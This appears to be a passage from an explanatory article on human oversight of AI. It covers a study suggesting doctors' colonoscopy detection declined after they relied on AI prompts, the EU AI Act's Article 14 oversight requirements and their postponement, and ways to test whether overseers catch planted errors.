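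All 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so inexperience can't explain the drop. The researchers suspect that the doctors had become used to being prompted and looked less carefully on their own. But they compared two periods and did not randomly assign doctors to use the system, so something else may have changed. For example, the centres did 1,382 examinations in the second period, including those with the system, compared with 795 in the first, and busier doctors may have hurried. Three months is also too short to show whether the doctors had lost skill or their attention had only shifted for a while.

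If the effect is real, it makes doctors less able to take over when a system fails, which is partly why hospitals keep them in charge. The longer the system works well, the less they practice the task themselves, and new doctors may never learn it properly. Working regularly without the system would help doctors keep the skill, though patients examined on those days might lose some benefit.

### What European law asks of overseers

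The European Union's AI Act relies on human oversight for systems that it classes as high-risk, including many used in hiring, credit and the courts. Article 14 requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, watch for malfunctions, remain aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, decide not to follow it, and stop the system. For systems that identify people at a distance, for example by their faces, at least two people must generally confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. Another article requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

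These duties do not apply yet. They were due to take effect in August 2026, but *The National Law Review* reported in July 2026 that an amendment had postponed the high-risk rules. The rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act lists, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover.

Article 14 requires the right abilities of overseers, but the trial in Pakistan suggests that people who are aware of automation bias can still give in to it. The article also sets no minimum for the share of errors that overseers must catch, so a company could train its staff, give them a stop button and still not know whether they notice errors. Airports test this with software that occasionally adds the image of a weapon to the X-ray of an ordinary bag, records whether the screener spots it, and then reveals the test. A hospital could similarly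 take old scans whose diagnosis is known, attach a wrong suggestion to each, and mix them into a radiologist's practice cases.
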